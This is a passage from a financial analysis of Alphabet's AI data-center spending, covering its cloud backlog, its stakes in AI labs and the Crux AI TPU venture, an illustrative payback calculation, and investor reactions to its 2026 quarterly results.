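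The backlog's uneven growth also suggests that it includes some very large contracts. It rose by more than $200 billion in the first quarter and by just over $50 billion in the second, whereas renewals by thousands of ordinary customers would produce a steadier increase.

Anthropic buys Alphabet's TPUs and is also one of Alphabet's largest investments. At the end of June, Alphabet held $124.3 billion of shares in private companies in one accounting category. It reported in its filing that these were primarily an investment in a single company, which it did not name. That company is most likely Anthropic, since SpaceX's shares were already trading publicly. The unnamed company that Alphabet has promised up to $20 billion may be the same one.

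Investing in a customer can make Alphabet's results look better than they are. Suppose Alphabet buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory spends it all on Google Cloud. Alphabet reports $10 billion of revenue, and its free cash flow rises because it includes the customer's payments but not the share purchase. In effect, Alphabet has accepted shares as payment for computing, and whether that was a good deal depends on what the shares are eventually worth.

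The problem is smaller if the laboratory pays mostly with money from its own customers or from other investors. The demand is also real, since the laboratory uses the computers. The larger danger is that if demand for AI fell sharply, laboratories might ask to renegotiate their contracts just as Alphabet's stakes in them lost value and its data center guarantees came due.

### The $16.8 billion Crux AI contract

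Crux AI, Google's joint venture with Blackstone, rents out TPUs and is majority-owned by Blackstone. StorageNewsletter's *Blackstone Announces Joint Venture with Google to Create New TPU Cloud* (2026) reported that Blackstone would initially invest $5 billion in equity and that the venture planned to have 500 megawatts of capacity in 2027.

Alphabet's September backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux. That is 3% of the total backlog, but about 35% of the third quarter's increase if the companies signed it in that quarter. Once Alphabet signs its planned backstops for the venture, it will be Crux's supplier, part-owner and guarantor.

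However, most of Crux's money comes from outside Alphabet. *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Crux had asked banks to raise a $22 billion loan to as much as $29 billion to buy more TPUs. The chips and Crux's customer contracts secure the loan. The banks would be unlikely to lend on those terms if they expected the chips to stand idle, though Alphabet's guarantees may make them less cautious.

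Crux's ability to find its own customers matters most. Faisal (2026), in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*, cites a December 2 Bloomberg report that Meta was close to leasing about 375 megawatts from Crux for five years, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. That would fill three-quarters of the capacity planned for 2027. Meta was also negotiating a separate contract with Google Cloud. The terms of the lease could still change. If Meta signs it, a large and profitable company will pay for most of the computing behind the Crux contract, but Crux would depend heavily on that one customer.

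### A payback example for $100 of infrastructure

An example shows the conditions under which a data center pays for itself. Suppose Alphabet spends $100 on infrastructure, split as in the earlier depreciation example, with $70 going to servers and networking equipment that last six years and $30 to buildings and power equipment that last 20. Customers pay $40 a year to use it, and energy, staff and other running costs are $12 a year. The example leaves out tax and the cost of developing Gemini, and begins when the servers start running.

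In this example, Alphabet receives $28 of cash a year and recovers its $100 after about 3.6 years. After six years it has received $168, a gain of $68, and the building may still be worth about $21. Yearly depreciation is $13.20, which leaves $14.80 of operating income, or 37% of revenue. The $40 of yearly revenue and $12 of yearly cash costs are invented, but they produce a margin close to Google Cloud's.

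The next table shows the value of each assumption at which Alphabet just recovers its $100 within the servers' life, with the other assumptions unchanged. It assigns no value to the building after that.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Value at which Alphabet breaks even | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40 a year | $28.70 a year | 28% lower |
| Life of the servers | 6 years | 3.6 years | 40% shorter |
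| Running costs | $12 a year | $23.30 a year | 94% higher |

The result depends most on revenue, which has the least room to fall short. Running costs could almost double before the investment lost money. Lenders and shareholders also expect more than breaking even. If they want a return of 8% a year, revenue can be at most 16% lower than in the example.

A server's revenue depends on how much customers use it and what they pay. The rental price of Nvidia's A100 fell by about 15–21% a year between 2020 and 2026, based on prices Zeoli collected. If revenue in the example starts at $40 and falls by 15% a year, Alphabet receives $94 over six years after running costs, so it loses $6 unless it can reuse the building.

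Long contracts help when prices fall. If a customer commits to pay $40 a year for the first three years, and the price then drops to the level the market has reached, Alphabet receives $111 over six years and gains $11. A large backlog makes the investment safer, but only if the contracts fix the price as well as the amount of spending. A customer who has promised to spend $1 billion at market prices can get more computing for the same money when prices fall.

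The example fits Google Cloud best. Roughly half of Alphabet's AI computing serves Search, YouTube and its own research, where no customer pays to use a server, so the revenue assumption is much harder to check for that half.

### What investors disagree about

David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, wrote after the October results that Cloud had performed as needed and that "The problem is everything else." According to Gerut, Wagner saw fear among investors that AI was taking business away from Google Search. Search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter instead of the 15% analysts had expected, a shortfall of about $1.7 billion. Advertising profit helps pay for the data centers, so a lasting slowdown would make Alphabet rely more on borrowing.

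The advertising figures in the third-quarter filing give Wagner's worry some support. Rijo reported that paid clicks on Google's own sites and apps rose 8% in the quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months. The average price per click rose 4% in both periods, so the slowdown came from the number of clicks. Searches are rising quickly, so people may be getting answers from AI without clicking on an ad.

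But part of the slowdown has less worrying explanations. Ashkenazi had warned in July that Search would face a harder comparison, because its growth had accelerated in the third quarter of 2025. She also expected exchange rates to reduce Alphabet's revenue growth slightly in the third quarter, after adding a percentage point in the second. And the soccer World Cup had lifted search use to a record in the second quarter. A single quarter of 12% growth does not show that AI is shrinking the business.

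Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives, took the opposite view from Wagner. He called the results "the Cloud print we have been waiting for" and thought Cloud's performance mattered more than the weaker Search number. Cloud's rising profit and years of contracted revenue support that view.

Luke Lango, who criticized the outside funding, agreed with Ives about demand. He also thought some investors were selling because of the paper loss on Alphabet's SpaceX shares, which he dismissed as "accounting noise."

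Wagner and Ives can both be right about the third quarter, when Cloud provided all of the growth in operating profit, excluding fines. They differ on whether Cloud can grow fast enough to make up for a slower Search business. Ives's case has the advantage of relying on contracts, but it assumes Cloud will keep its margin as depreciation catches up with spending. Two or three more quarters of slow growth in paid clicks would strengthen Wagner's case.

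### The share price after the results

Alphabet's shares fell after both the July and October results. In October they fell more than 11% in late trading, and EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026) reported a drop of nearly 13% the next day, which erased more than $500 billion of market value. Gerut put the late-trading loss at more than $280 billion. That figure is too small for an 11% fall in a company worth almost $4 trillion, so it may date from earlier in the evening.

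Investors learned several things at once, although the EconoTimes headline suggests that capital spending caused the fall in the stock. Advertising revenue was below estimates, and free cash flow was more negative than in the second quarter. Wheatley (2026) emphasized revenue and earnings in *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*, but total revenue missed the consensus by only about 0.2%, and earnings per share included the loss on securities.

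The spending plan had not changed since July, so it was not news in October. The higher plan was news in July, but Alphabet announced it alongside its first negative free cash flow and a disappointing operating margin. A share price reflects investors' reactions to all of this news, so the size of a fall cannot show how much of it was due to spending.
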